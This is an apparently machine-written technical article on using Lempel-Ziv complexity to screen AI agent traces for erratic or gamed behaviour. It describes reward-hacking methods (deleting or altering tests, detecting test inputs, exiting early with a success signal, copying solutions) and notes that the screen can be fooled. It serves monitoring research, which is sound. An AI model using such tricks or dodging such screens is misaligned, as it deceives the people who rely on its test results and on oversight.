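# Lempel-Ziv complexity as a screen for erratic or gamed behaviour in AI systems

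## What Lempel-Ziv complexity is and what a behavioural screen would need from it

Lempel-Ziv complexity measures how many new patterns a sequence of symbols contains. A program reads the sequence from left to right and cuts it into phrases, ending a phrase each time the symbols stop matching something earlier in the sequence. The complexity, written c, is the number of phrases. A record of coin tosses has many more phrases than a repetitive sequence of the same length. Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv introduced the measure in 1976. Neuroscientists have since used it on brain recordings, for instance to tell sleep and anaesthesia from wakefulness. *A Survey on Complexity Measures of Pseudo-Random Sequences* (2024) treats it as a classical tool of cryptography, where it shows how far a supposedly random sequence can be compressed.

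AI systems that work on a task over many steps also produce sequences, so the same count might give an early sign that a system's behaviour has become erratic or that the system is gaming the test used to judge it.

### Traces

A coding agent is a language model with access to software tools. *SWE-Critix* (2026), a paper on checking such agents' work, describes how they can inspect a collection of code, edit files, run commands and tests, and use the results to refine their solutions. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a fault. The agent reads a file, edits a line, runs the tests, finds that one still fails, then edits and tests again. The record of these actions in time order is its trace. If we write R for read, E for edit and T for test, the trace is the string R E T E T. The finite set of symbols is the alphabet, and its size, k, is 3 here. The length of the string, n, is 5.

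That string leaves out a lot, including what the agent changed and why the test failed. A finer coding would keep more of this information but would need a larger alphabet.

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) coded twelve public datasets of agent runs in this way, including runs of software repair, web navigation and customer service. When a message called a tool, they generally used the tool's name as the symbol. Otherwise they used cruder labels, such as who sent the message and what type of content it held. This gave alphabets of between 6 and 42 symbols. They say an agent's run is usually tens to hundreds of steps long. A trace can also consist of the tokens (words and word fragments) that a model writes, in which case the alphabet is the model's whole vocabulary, often many tens of thousands of symbols.

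### Entropy and entropy rate

Here are two sequences of sixteen symbols:

- 0101010101010101
- 0110001011101001

Each holds eight 0s and eight 1s. Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, depends only on such proportions. If symbol i makes up a share $p_i$ of the sequence, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

which comes to exactly 1 bit for both. That is the uncertainty of somebody who draws one symbol blindly from the pile, and shuffling the pile does not change it.

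Somebody who reads the alternating sequence from the left is in a much better position, because after a few symbols the next one is obvious. The entropy rate captures this. It is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next symbol once all earlier ones are known. A source that strictly alternates has an entropy rate of 0, and a fair coin has an entropy rate of 1 bit. (Strictly speaking the entropy rate belongs to the process that produces the symbols. Sixteen symbols on a page only allow an estimate of it, and a poor one.)

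Lempel-Ziv complexity tracks the entropy rate. The alternating sequence has three phrases: 0, then 1, then everything else, since the remainder just copies the opening pair over and over. It would still have three phrases if it were a million symbols long. The irregular sequence has seven, 0·1·10·001·0111·0100·1, and the count would go on climbing if the coin tosses continued. Ziv later proved the general connection, which Estevez-Rams, Lora Serrano and colleagues (2013), in *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size*, state for an ergodic source, meaning one whose long-run statistics show up in any single long sample. As n grows without limit, the normalised complexity

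$$\frac{c \, \log_k n}{n}$$

approaches the entropy rate, on a scale where 1 stands for k equally likely and independent symbols. The guarantee covers only the limit, and on short traces the value is biased.

The difference between the two quantities is large for agents. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) proposes several entropy signals for monitoring agents, including the plain entropy of their actions. In a small demonstration, an agent that drafts study plans went through five different steps, once each, so its action entropy was $\log_2 5$, or 2.322 bits. The same five steps in a senseless order would have had the same entropy.

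Cho and colleagues found that, across their datasets, knowing an agent's last action cut the uncertainty about its next one by 51 to 68 per cent. Knowing earlier actions as well can only reduce it further, so the entropy rate of these agents is at most about half their entropy. Their normal behaviour is therefore much more regular than its mix of actions suggests, but it is not a fixed loop, so a measure of the entropy rate has some room to rise or fall when something goes wrong.

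### Where the measure came from, and what it misses

In the 1960s the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed defining the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A one-line program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is almost always about as long as one that simply lists them. This length, now called Kolmogorov complexity, is close to an ideal measure of pattern because any kind of regularity in a sequence lowers it. The choice of programming language matters little because, under fairly mild conditions, it changes the length by no more than a constant, as Zenil (2020) explains in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*. However, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every sequence.

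Lempel and Ziv got round this by allowing only a very limited programming language. *On the analysis of signals in a permutation Lempel–Ziv complexity* (Mateos, Zozor and Olivarez, 2018) describes it as a language of copying and pasting. Each step extends the sequence by copying part of what is already there and then adding one symbol, which may be new. Lempel-Ziv complexity is the smallest number of steps needed to build the whole sequence. In their 1976 paper, *On the Complexity of Finite Sequences*, Lempel and Ziv did not claim to have an absolute measure of complexity, because they believed none existed. In a passage reproduced in Ruffini's *Lempel-Ziv Complexity Reference* (2017), they described a simple machine that scans a sequence and "adds a new word to its memory" whenever it reaches a string of digits not already there. They judged complexity by the size of that vocabulary and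 how fast it grows.

A year later Ziv and Lempel (1977), in *A Universal Algorithm for Sequential Data Compression*, adapted the copying procedure to compress files. Their encoder replaces a stretch of text with the position of an earlier occurrence, the length of the match and the symbol that follows the stretch. Compressors such as gzip build on this work, so the size of a zipped trace is roughly related to its phrase count.

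Lempel-Ziv complexity detects only regularity that comes from copying. A short program can print any number of digits of π, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, but they contain no more repetition than chance would produce. Estevez-Rams and colleagues computed the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the binary digits of π, the square root of 2 and the golden ratio, and could not tell any of the three from a random sequence. They also built sequences by going through all strings of length one, two, three and so on, and appending each string that would count as a new phrase. A short program can do this, yet the result has more phrases than a typical random sequence of the same length. They conclude that the measure "can be fooled by an intelligent enough agent", where "agent" means anything that can devise a sequence.

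A long sequence with a low value is regular, because the short list of copying steps is itself a compact description of it, but a high value means only that little of the sequence could be copied from earlier parts. The sequence may still follow another kind of pattern. If every file has its own symbol, for example, an agent that opens forty files in alphabetical order produces forty different symbols with nothing to copy, so it scores like an agent that opens forty files at random.

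### Erratic behaviour and gamed behaviour

Behaviour is erratic when it has become less predictable, or has broken down, relative to the system's own baseline. The baseline is the range of values the measure takes while the system is known to behave normally. Each system needs its own baseline because an agent that researches open questions may vary its actions a great deal every day, while an agent that answers billing queries hardly varies them.

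Most recent work on unpredictable AI instead compares repeated runs of the same task. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) generally ran each question at least 30 times and calculated the share of a model's error that was due to variation between runs. A share of 0 means that the model errs in the same way every time, and a share of 1 means that its errors have no consistent direction. The share rose as the models they tested reasoned for longer or took more actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also compares repeated runs, by how often each action occurs and in what order.

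Lempel-Ziv complexity, computed on one trace, measures variety within a single run, not between runs. An agent that settles into a different rigid routine each time it starts is very inconsistent between runs but very repetitive within each one. The result of Hägele and colleagues is therefore a reason to worry more about erratic behaviour on long tasks, but it is not evidence that the phrase count would rise on those tasks.

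Behaviour is gamed when it earns a high score or reward without doing what the score was meant to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, gives the example of an imaginary household robot. The robot's designers want a tidy house but reward it for leaving little visible clutter, so it may learn to hide things under the tables.

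Reward hacking is the form of gamed behaviour that researchers have studied most, and much of the recent work on it concerns code. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual set-up. The agent receives a description of a fault and the code repository from before the fix. Hidden tests, which fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, determine the reward. An agent can pass without repairing anything if it alters or deletes tests, writes code that recognises the test inputs, or makes the program exit early with a success signal. It can also copy the real solution if it finds it in the environment.

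Researchers define gaming differently. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only when the agent's commands show its purpose, for example when it edits the program that collects the results. The benchmark includes attempts that were blocked and lists ambiguous cases separately. A blocked attempt earns no reward, so the definition above would exclude it. Such differences make rates of gaming hard to compare across studies.

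A phrase count relates more directly to erratic behaviour than to gamed behaviour. The trace itself shows whether it has become less regular, but whether the behaviour is gamed depends on what somebody wanted, and the symbols may hold no sign of that. For example, the agent that repaired the fault on its second attempt and an agent whose second edit deleted the failing test both produce the trace R E T E T.

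### What a screen needs

A screen is a quick first test that picks out cases for a closer look, so it doesn't have to be conclusive. The audit in *OWE-Bench* had two such stages. Language models read every trial, and people then checked each finding that went into the count by hand against the commands, the instructions and the grading program. But having a language model read everything is fairly expensive. Counting Lempel-Ziv phrases takes a fraction of a second per trace and requires neither access to the model's internals nor known bad cases to learn from.

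Arigbabu proposes treating an unusual entropy value as a reason to read an agent's trace, since the value alone is ambiguous. Low entropy may mean that the agent is focused or that it is stuck in a rut, and high entropy may mean useful exploration or a failure to settle on anything. One of Arigbabu's examples is an alert for an agent that has always relied on a single retrieval tool and suddenly spreads its calls over several. The proposal is sensible, but the accompanying study, with 72 synthetic runs and six real ones, did not test whether such alerts catch bad behaviour.

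For Lempel-Ziv complexity to serve as a screen, three conditions have to hold.

**The behaviour must move the measure in a known direction.** Erratic behaviour can move it either way, since an agent stuck in a loop produces fewer phrases than normal and an agent that thrashes about produces more. An alarm can flag both unusually low and unusually high counts, but then ordinary traces can trigger it in two ways. For gamed behaviour, the direction is not obvious. If gaming raises the count in one system, lowers it in another and doesn't change it in a third, no general threshold will detect it.

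**The traces must be long and clean enough.** Neuroscientists commonly apply the measure to thousands of samples at a time, but many agent runs have fewer than a hundred steps. In a short trace, adding or removing one phrase changes the total by a sizeable fraction. A stray symbol from a logging fault or a dropped connection can also interrupt a copy and add phrases unrelated to the agent's behaviour.

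**False alarms must be few enough to review.** The false-alarm rate is the share of normal traces that a screen wrongly flags. At a rate of 5 per cent, a company whose agents produce 10,000 normal traces a day would have 500 false alarms to inspect. At ten minutes each, that is more than 80 hours of review a day. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many bad traces the screen also catches, and on whether a simpler rule, such as flagging any edit to a test file, would catch them with less review.

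## Counting the phrases and normalising the count

A baseline is useful only if everyone who measures the same trace gets the same number. That takes some care, because several calculations are called Lempel-Ziv complexity. The original, from 1976, is simple enough to do by hand.

### The 1976 rule

Read the sequence from the left and build one phrase at a time:

1. Start a phrase with the next unread symbol.
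2. Look for the phrase in everything that comes before its own last symbol.
3. If it is there, add the next symbol and look again. If it isn't, the last symbol has made the phrase new, so cut after it and go back to step 1.
4. If the sequence runs out in the middle of a phrase, count the unfinished phrase too.

Lempel and Ziv's own example was 0001101001000101. It splits into

0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101

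so c = 6. The first symbol has nothing before it, so 0 is a phrase on its own. The next symbol is another 0, which is a copy. Adding one more gives 00, and this is also a copy, because the text before its last symbol is 00. Then comes the first 1 in the whole sequence, so 001 is new and the phrase ends there.

The next phrase starts with a 1, which has just occurred, but 10 has not, so the phrase ends after the 0. The next two phrases are 100 and 1000, each repeating the previous phrase and adding a 0 to form a new string.

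That leaves 101, which has already occurred at positions five to seven, across the cut between 10 and 100. The sequence ends here, so no further symbol can make the phrase new. It still counts, because c is the number of copying steps needed to build the whole sequence, and the last three symbols need a sixth step. Szczepański's formal definition in *On the Distribution Function of the Complexity of Finite Sequences* requires every phrase to be new "except possibly the last one". *Lempel-Ziv complexity analysis of one dimensional cellular automata* (2015) gives another example, 1 · 10 · 111 · 010 · 0001 · 1, where the leftover is a single 1.

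Traces will often end partway through a phrase, since a task can finish or a window can close at any point. A program that drops the unfinished phrase would report 5 instead of 6 for Lempel and Ziv's example, which is a large error for such a small count.

Step 2 lets a phrase overlap with the text it copies, so one phrase can cover a loop however many times it repeats. This is why strict alternation never produces more than three phrases. The agent's earlier trace, R E T E T, splits into four phrases, R · E · T · ET, and further rounds of editing and testing would only lengthen the last one.

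Lempel and Ziv proved that cutting as late as possible also gives the fewest steps of any copy-and-paste construction. *Mixing Bandt-Pompe and Lempel-Ziv approaches* (Zozor, Mateos and Lamberti, 2013) gives the intuition that if every step stopped while its copy could still be extended, some of the steps would be unnecessary.

### A short program

In the following pseudocode, positions start at 0 and s[a:b] means the symbols from position a up to, but not including, position b.

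```
count_phrases(s):
    n = length of s
    c = 0
    start = 0
    while start < n:
        len = 1
        while start + len <= n and
              s[start : start+len] occurs in s[0 : start+len-1]:
            len = len + 1
        c = c + 1
        start = start + len
    return c
```

Anyone who runs this on an agent's trace should first replace each action with a single character. Otherwise the search can match in the wrong place, for example by finding the tool name "read" inside "read_file".

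The program makes about one search per symbol, and each search may cover everything up to that point, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the length. A computer can make the 10,000 or so comparisons for a trace of 100 actions almost instantly, but a million tokens would need around a trillion, which is too slow for routine use.

*Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (Aragón-Pérez, Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that finds the phrases faster. It first sorts all the suffixes of the sequence, meaning the stretches that run from each position to the end. Suffixes that begin alike end up next to each other, so the library can quickly find the longest earlier match for every position and read off the phrases. It handles sequences of up to a billion symbols, so computing time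 is no obstacle for agent traces.

The count also suits live monitoring because it never falls as a trace grows. Szczepański's analysis shows that when the last phrase is already new, the next symbol begins another phrase and raises c by one, while c stays the same if that phrase is still a copy.

### Normalising by length

A long trace nearly always has more phrases than a short one, so a raw count means little without the length of the sequence. The usual remedy is to divide the count by the number of phrases expected in a random sequence of the same length.

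A source that picks each symbol independently and with equal probability from an alphabet of k symbols can produce $k^L$ different strings of length L. After n symbols, a phrase has about n places to copy from. Nearly all strings of length L have already occurred if $k^L$ is much smaller than n, and hardly any have if it is much larger, so copies tend to end near the length at which $k^L = n$, which is $L = \log_k n$. A sequence of n symbols therefore holds about $n / \log_k n$ phrases, and dividing the phrase count c by this number gives the normalised complexity, $c \log_k(n) / n$.

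Copies run longer when the source is more predictable. If the entropy rate is h bits, only about $2^{hL}$ strings of length L are likely, so copies end after about $\log_2(n)/h$ symbols and the count is about $hn / \log_2 n$. Putting this count into the formula gives $h / \log_2 k$, which is the entropy rate as a share of its maximum.

This argument is rough, but Ziv's theorem makes it exact in the limit of infinite length. Half of the proof given by Aragón-Pérez and colleagues uses compression. The copying steps amount to a compressed version of the sequence, and no lossless compressor can do better than the entropy rate in the long run, so the normalised count can't settle below that rate. A separate bound on the number of phrases shows that the count can't settle above it either.

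The theorem holds for stationary, ergodic sources. A source is stationary if the probability of any given string does not change over time. An agent that reads files, then edits them, then runs tests is not stationary, because a string of edits is much more likely in the middle of the trace than at the start. A source is ergodic, as before, if any single long output is representative of it. An agent that picks one of several rigid routines at the start and never leaves it is not ergodic, because one run contains no information about the other routines.

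Most tasks have a beginning, a middle and an end, so agent traces are unlikely to meet the first condition. They are also far from infinite. The theorem gives a reason to expect that an agent's score will tend to rise with unpredictability, but it doesn't justify reading the score as an entropy rate.

Lempel and Ziv's example shows how far off a short sequence can be. It has 16 binary symbols, and $\log_2 16 = 4$, so the normalised complexity is

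$$\frac{6 \times 4}{16} = 1.5$$

although the supposed ceiling is 1. The other end of the scale is no better. Sixteen symbols of strict alternation, 0101 and so on, have three phrases and score 0.75, although a source that alternates has an entropy rate of 0. Nor is this confined to tiny examples: Estevez-Rams and colleagues point out that values above 1 can occur even in very long sequences. The two scores do at least come out in the right order, so they can still serve to compare one sequence of 16 symbols with another.

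Counts from sequences with the same length and alphabet can be compared without normalisation. Thölke, Arcand-Lavigne and colleagues (2025), in *Caffeine induces age-dependent increases in brain complexity and criticality during sleep*, used the formula because signal length strongly influences the raw count. However, they computed all their measures on 20-second stretches of brain signal at 256 samples per second, so each stretch had 5,120 samples. Because they also used two symbols throughout, the formula multiplied every count by the same constant. Similarly, an alarm that always uses one window length and one alphabet will flag the same windows with or without the formula.

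The normalised score also depends on k, which Thölke and colleagues describe as the number of unique characters in the signal. This definition is harmless in their case because they turned each signal into 0s and 1s by splitting it at its median. But suppose an agent with twelve tools gets stuck between two of them. If the program recounts the alphabet in every window, k drops from 12 to 2, which multiplies the score by about 3.6 and could hide the loop. If the agent gets stuck on a single tool, k is 1 and the logarithm is undefined. It is safer to fix k in advance as the number of symbols in the coding scheme.

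### Other calculations under the same name

A second compression method, published in 1978 and usually called LZ78, cuts sequences differently. It maintains a dictionary of complete phrases, and each new phrase is the shortest string that is not yet an entry. Siboni and Cohen (2015), in *Universal Anomaly Detection*, who turn this dictionary into a probability model of normal behaviour, illustrate the rule with the sequence aabdbbacbbda. It splits into eight phrases:

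a · ab · d · b · ba · c · bb · da

Under the 1976 rule the same sequence has seven:

a · ab · d · bb · ac · bbd · a

The two rules differ at the fifth symbol, b. Under the 1976 rule, this b is a copy because b has already occurred as the second half of ab, so the phrase continues. LZ78 ends the phrase at this b because b has no dictionary entry of its own.

The gap between the two counts can be much larger than one phrase on repetitive sequences. For 990 zeros in a row, the 1976 rule gives two phrases, a single 0 and then one long copy. LZ78 can extend an existing entry by only one symbol at a time, so it gives 44 phrases, from 0, 00 and 000 up to a string of 44 zeros. An agent stuck in a loop would therefore stand out much more sharply under the 1976 rule.

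LZ78 is also usually normalised differently. *Lempel-Ziv Complexity, Empirical Entropies, and Chain Rules* (Merhav, 2025) defines the normalised complexity as $c \log_2 c / n$. A compressor can store each phrase as a pointer to one of about c earlier phrases plus one more symbol. Each pointer takes about $\log_2 c$ bits, so the compressed sequence takes roughly $c \log_2 c$ bits, and dividing by n gives bits per symbol. For alphabets of more than two symbols, this value can exceed 1 even in the limit, so the table below uses logarithms to base k for both rules.

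| Sequence | 1976 phrases | 1976 score, c log_k(n)/n | 1978 phrases | 1978 score, c log_k(c)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0001101001000101 (k = 2) | 6 | 1.50 | 7 | 1.23 |
| aabdbbacbbda (k = 4) | 7 | 1.05 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 990 zeros (k = 2) | 2 | 0.02 | 44 | 0.24 |

Both scores approach the entropy rate as the output of a stationary ergodic source gets longer. On traces of realistic length they can differ a lot, as the bottom row shows, and no single factor converts one into the other.

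Szczepański also lists variants that search only a fixed number of preceding symbols, and others that allow a phrase to occur a set number of times before it stops counting as new.

Many people measure the size of a compressed file instead of counting phrases. This is convenient because every computer has a compressor, but the number of bytes depends partly on engineering choices unrelated to the trace. The gzip format adds at least 18 bytes of header and checksum to every file. Lempel and Ziv's example is only 16 bytes long when stored at one byte per symbol, so gzip would make it longer. LZ4, a compressor built for speed, adds about 15 bytes in its standard file format.

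The compressors also differ in what they treat as a repeat. gzip copies only strings of three bytes or more, from at most the last 32 kilobytes, and then recodes the result so that common symbols take fewer bits. LZ4 needs a match of at least four bytes and has no recoding stage. Suppose an agent often runs a test straight after an edit, at scattered points with nothing else in common. Those pairs lower the 1976 count but are too short for either compressor to copy, although gzip may still save some space because edits and tests are common symbols. Estevez-Rams and colleagues warn against confusing the 1976 complexity with estimates based on the length of a compressed file.

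Even software that follows the 1976 paper can give different answers. Thai's MATLAB function *calc_lz_complexity* offers two counts. The count described above is labelled exhaustive, and the other, labelled primitive, divides the sequence differently and is never smaller. The function's version history on MathWorks shows that an early release divided the count by n, and version 1.2.0 switched to dividing by $n / \log_2 n$. This change raises the score for Lempel and Ziv's example from 0.375 to 1.5.

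A threshold from one program is meaningless for another. Any of these measures might work as a screen, but only if the same code and settings produce both the baseline and the values compared with it. A published value is of little use without the counting rule and normalisation used to produce it.

### Normalising with surrogates

The formula compares a trace with an idealised random sequence of infinite length. An alternative is to generate artificial sequences of the same length as the trace, called surrogates, and count their phrases with the same program. Any distortion caused by the short length then affects both counts. Aragón-Pérez and colleagues use surrogates when they estimate how much one sequence helps to predict another, because a surrogate "reproduces the bias of the real estimate". Researchers have also used surrogates in studies of mouse behaviour.

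To test whether a trace is as complex as a random sequence, the analyst generates perhaps 1,000 random surrogates of length n, with all k symbols equally likely, and divides the trace's phrase count by their average count. A result near 1 means that the trace has about as many phrases as a random sequence of its length. A score of 1 from the formula doesn't mean this at finite lengths. Szczepański cites a result from Lempel and Ziv's paper that the chance of a random sequence scoring 1 or less shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer. Typical random sequences therefore score somewhat above 1 and approach it only in the limit.

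Szczepański derives a formula that gives the exact distribution of c for random sequences of length n + 1 from the distribution for length n. An analyst could use it to find how unusual a count is without simulating surrogate sequences.

Estevez-Rams and colleagues built sequences with more phrases than a typical random one, so random surrogates don't provide a firm upper limit. They suggest dividing by the phrase count of such a sequence instead. For 16 binary symbols, their method gives the seven phrases 0 · 1 · 00 · 11 · 000 · 101 · 0000, so Lempel and Ziv's example scores 6/7, or 0.86. This keeps every score between 0 and 1, but it isn't clearly more accurate. In their tests on sequences of 100,000 symbols, it came closer to the true entropy rate for a chaotic system called the logistic map, while the standard formula generally came closer for biased coin tosses.

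For agents, random surrogates have a more basic drawback, which is that they make every action equally common. If 80 per cent of an agent's actions are edits, its trace will have fewer phrases than such a surrogate, even if the edits come in no particular order. Shuffled surrogates avoid this by rearranging the trace's own symbols at random, which keeps the frequencies and tests only the order. For example, the alternating and irregular sequences of sixteen symbols from earlier are shuffles of each other, so only the order can account for the gap between three phrases and seven.

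The share of shuffles with a count at least as low as the real one shows how easily chance could have produced so few phrases. With a very short trace, it is easy to check every possible order. R E T E T has 30 possible orders, of which 26 have four phrases and four have three. The real trace has four, so its count gives no evidence of any pattern, although a person reading it will see a sensible routine of editing and testing.

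On longer traces, a normal agent's phrase count should be well below that of its shuffled traces, because Cho and colleagues found that the last action removes at least half of the uncertainty about the next one. A ratio below 1 is therefore not alarming in itself. A ratio that climbs towards 1 would suggest that the agent's actions have lost their usual order, and one that drops far below the baseline would suggest a loop.

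Shuffling can also preserve some of the order. Aragón-Pérez and colleagues describe a method, due to Melchert and Hartmann, that cuts a sequence into blocks of fixed length and shuffles the blocks. Blocks of two actions preserve many of the pairs in which a test follows an edit. If the real trace still has fewer phrases than these shuffled traces, it contains patterns longer than two actions.

Surrogates also help with compressed file sizes. If an analyst compresses the trace and its shuffles with gzip and subtracts one size from the other, the fixed overhead cancels. Dividing the sizes instead would leave the overhead in both and pull the ratio towards 1, most strongly for short traces.

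## Coding behaviour into symbols, and what noise does to the result

Before anyone can count phrases, somebody has to turn behaviour into a string of symbols. This choice can matter more than any choice of formula. Suppose a customer-service agent has a tool that looks up an order. Each call contains the order number and a random request ID, which the software generates to match replies to calls. On Monday the agent gets stuck and looks up the same order ten times. On Tuesday it looks up ten different orders once each, as it should. Here are the phrase counts under three codings:

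| Each symbol consists of | One order, ten times | Ten orders, once each |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | 2 | 2 |
| Tool name, order number and request ID | 10 | 10 |
| Tool name and order number | 2 | 10 |

Coding each call by tool name alone turns both days into one symbol repeated ten times, so the useful work looks like a loop. Including the request ID makes every call different, which hides the loop. Only the third coding separates the two days, and it requires someone to know in advance that the order number matters and the request ID doesn't.

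### From a log to an alphabet

Tool names are the easiest symbols to get. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow required procedures, stores the name, arguments and result of every call and also reports the run as a flat list of tool names. Such a list works well when each tool does one job. But many coding agents do most of their work through a command line, so searching, deleting and testing can all appear under the name "bash".

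For one set of coding runs, Cho and colleagues grouped the commands into types such as search, navigate, edit and execute. The main pattern of searching, editing and executing was clear after 80 traces, but new rare commands kept appearing until about the 1,200th. A symbol that has not occurred before always ends a phrase, so a trace has at least as many phrases as it has different symbols. A coding scheme therefore needs a symbol for "anything else", or the alphabet will keep growing after the baseline is complete.

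Another choice is whether to log the tools' replies. If a reply, t, follows every action, the trace R E T E T becomes R t E t T t E t T t. The length doubles from 5 to 10, but the phrase count rises only from 4 to 5 because the replies are predictable. The normalised score drops from 1.17 to 0.83, even though the agent has done the same thing.

Cho and colleagues included tool replies in their symbol sequences. In their retail customer-service data, a tool reply followed every order look-up, so some of the regularity they measured between consecutive symbols comes from the log format rather than the agent's decisions.

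Including arguments in the symbols adds detail, but it can make the alphabet as large as the trace is long. Zozor and colleagues warn that when a sequence is short compared with its alphabet, its complexity will probably be close to its length, except in very simple cases such as a constant signal. The complexity count then contains little information beyond the number of steps.

Behaviour can also be coded more coarsely, by broad action type. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) use a language model to bridge the "vocabulary gap" between raw commands and meaningful categories. The model first reads a batch of runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the results. It then merges categories that mean the same thing, goes through each run again, and gives every step an action label and a result label from the merged list. One result label, for instance,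 marks output that reveals an exploitable file.

This method adapts to new tasks without anyone writing rules, and the researchers say smaller models can handle the final labelling. As a screen, though, it needs a language model to read every step, which gives up much of the saving in compute that makes phrase counting attractive. The categories also come from runs already seen, so new kinds of behaviour may be given an existing label.

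If each token is a symbol, nobody has to choose categories. But a vocabulary may contain $k = 100{,}000$ tokens, and for a text of $n = 1{,}000$ tokens, $\log_k n$ is then 0.6. The normalised score could not exceed 0.6 even if no token ever repeated.

To measure an agent's behaviour, the analyst should keep only the tokens that the model wrote. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined real runs from several current systems and found that tool output made up the largest share of the text that accumulates as an agent works, so a phrase count over the whole text would mostly describe the files and web pages the agent opened.

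### Deng's four-letter code

A very small alphabet makes these trade-offs easier to follow. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) codes every step as X (explore), E (execute), P (plan) or V (verify). Its data are 347 traces collected over eight days from DunCrew, an agent system that runs on the user's own device and has more than 20 tools. The tasks included software development, web search, document writing and data analysis.

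A program chooses the letter by going through these rules in order:

1. V, if the agent reads something it has recently written, retries the same tool straight after an error, or compiles or tests after writing.
2. X, if it searches the web, or reads or searches something it has not opened before. An unknown tool also counts as X if its parameters suggest reading.
3. P, if the model itself marks the step as reasoning or planning.
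4. E, for everything else, such as writing files and running commands.

An agent that lists a directory, reads a file, writes a fix and runs the tests produces the sequence X X E V. The table gives each letter's share of the 3,015 steps and how often each letter came next.

| Letter | Share of steps | Next is X | Next is E | Next is P | Next is V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 46.6% | 57.2% | 23.0% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
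| E | 37.5% | 20.1% | 68.0% | 9.8% | 2.1% |
| P | 12.6% | 56.8% | 20.7% | 0.0% | 22.5% |
| V | 3.3% | 39.1% | 19.5% | 40.2% | 1.1% |

Four equally common letters would have an entropy of 2 bits. These letters are far from equally common, and their entropy is

$$-(0.466\log_2 0.466 + 0.375\log_2 0.375 + 0.126\log_2 0.126 + 0.033\log_2 0.033) \approx 1.58 \text{ bits}$$

A long random ordering of them would therefore have a normalised complexity of about 1.58/2, or 0.79, instead of 1. (Shuffled surrogates allow for this because they keep the letter shares.)

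The real order lowers the figure slightly further. Averaged over the rows of the table, the uncertainty about the next letter is about 1.38 bits when the current letter is known. That is 13 per cent less than 1.58 and corresponds to a score of 0.69. Longer patterns may lower the score more. Even so, this code leaves more room to detect loops than to detect thrashing. An agent that kept the same mix of steps but lost all order between neighbouring steps might only move from 0.69 to 0.79, whereas an agent stuck in a loop would fall towards 0 on a long trace.

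The rules also give some very different actions the same symbol, such as E for both writing and deleting a file. Taken literally, they also assign E when an agent re-opens a file it has already read and not changed, since this is neither new nor a check on recent writing. The model marks its own planning steps, so a change in how it labels them would alter the trace even if its actions stayed the same.

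The code also doesn't fit all systems equally well. Deng applied it to 2,000 public traces from the coding agent SWE-agent, which must issue a command on every turn and so never produces a P. Most of the traces came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose symbols were 43 per cent X, 40 per cent E and 17 per cent V. A long random ordering of these letters would score 0.74 with k, the number of possible symbols, set to 4, and 0.94 with k set to 3.

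The letter shares from the 347 original traces also mix guided and unguided behaviour, so they are not a clean baseline. Partway through the eight days, Deng switched on a program that sends the agent corrective messages, for example when it has explored for too long without doing anything else. The program intervened in 193 of the traces.

### Numerical signals

Some records of AI systems consist of numbers, such as the response time of each step or the commands sent to a robot's joints. The usual way to turn these into symbols is to write 1 for values above the median and 0 for the rest, as Thölke and colleagues did with brain signals.

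Coding each value only as above or below the median discards its size. Response times that alternate between 1 and 9 seconds give the same string as response times that alternate between 4 and 6. If the analyst recalculates the median for each window, the string doesn't change when a system suddenly takes twice as long over every step. With the median fixed at its baseline value, a uniformly slow system may produce only 1s and look stuck.

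Zozor and colleagues showed how much the result can depend on the threshold. They used the logistic map, a simple formula whose output settles on one value, cycles between two, four, eight or more values, or becomes chaotic, depending on one parameter. With a threshold of 0.5, the Lempel-Ziv count did not register the change from one value to two, because both values lay above 0.5. With a threshold of 2/3, it registered that change but not the later ones.

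More levels do not always help. The same researchers split a recording of brain activity during an epileptic seizure into ten-second windows and divided the range of each window into 2, 4, 8 or 16 equal levels. Whichever number they used, the count did not show when the seizure began. Scaling the levels to fit each window removed any overall increase in amplitude.

Rank-order coding, which Bandt and Pompe had introduced for another measure, worked better. The analyst takes a few successive values and records only their order, so 5, 9, 2 becomes "middle, highest, lowest". The analyst then moves along one value and repeats the step, producing a string of patterns. Three values have six possible orders, and four have 24. With four values per pattern, the phrase count changed clearly at the start of the seizure and at several later stages. This was a single recording of one patient, so it shows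 that the choice of coding can matter a great deal, but not that rank-order coding is generally better.

Rank-order coding also lowers the maximum score. Neighbouring patterns of three values share two of them, so only three of the six patterns can follow any given one. The entropy rate is therefore at most $\log_2 3$ bits per symbol, compared with $\log_2 6$ if any pattern could follow any other, and even a random signal scores no more than about 0.61 in the limit of long sequences.

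*Advanced analytical methods to assess physical activity behavior using accelerometer time series* (Backes, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) reviews ways of analysing data from wearable motion sensors. It lists noise and the loss of detail from thresholding as weaknesses of ordinary Lempel-Ziv complexity, and describes the rank-order version as robust to noise because it ignores absolute values. But only one of the 24 studies reviewed used that version.

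Rank-order coding is not robust when a signal is nearly constant, which is likely to matter for AI systems. If a response time barely changes, tiny fluctuations determine the order, and the coding turns a flat signal into a random-looking string. Zozor and colleagues treat values as equal when they differ by less than a chosen tolerance, though this adds another setting to choose. In the logistic map, a tolerance of 0.001 stopped small, dying oscillations from looking like permanent ones.

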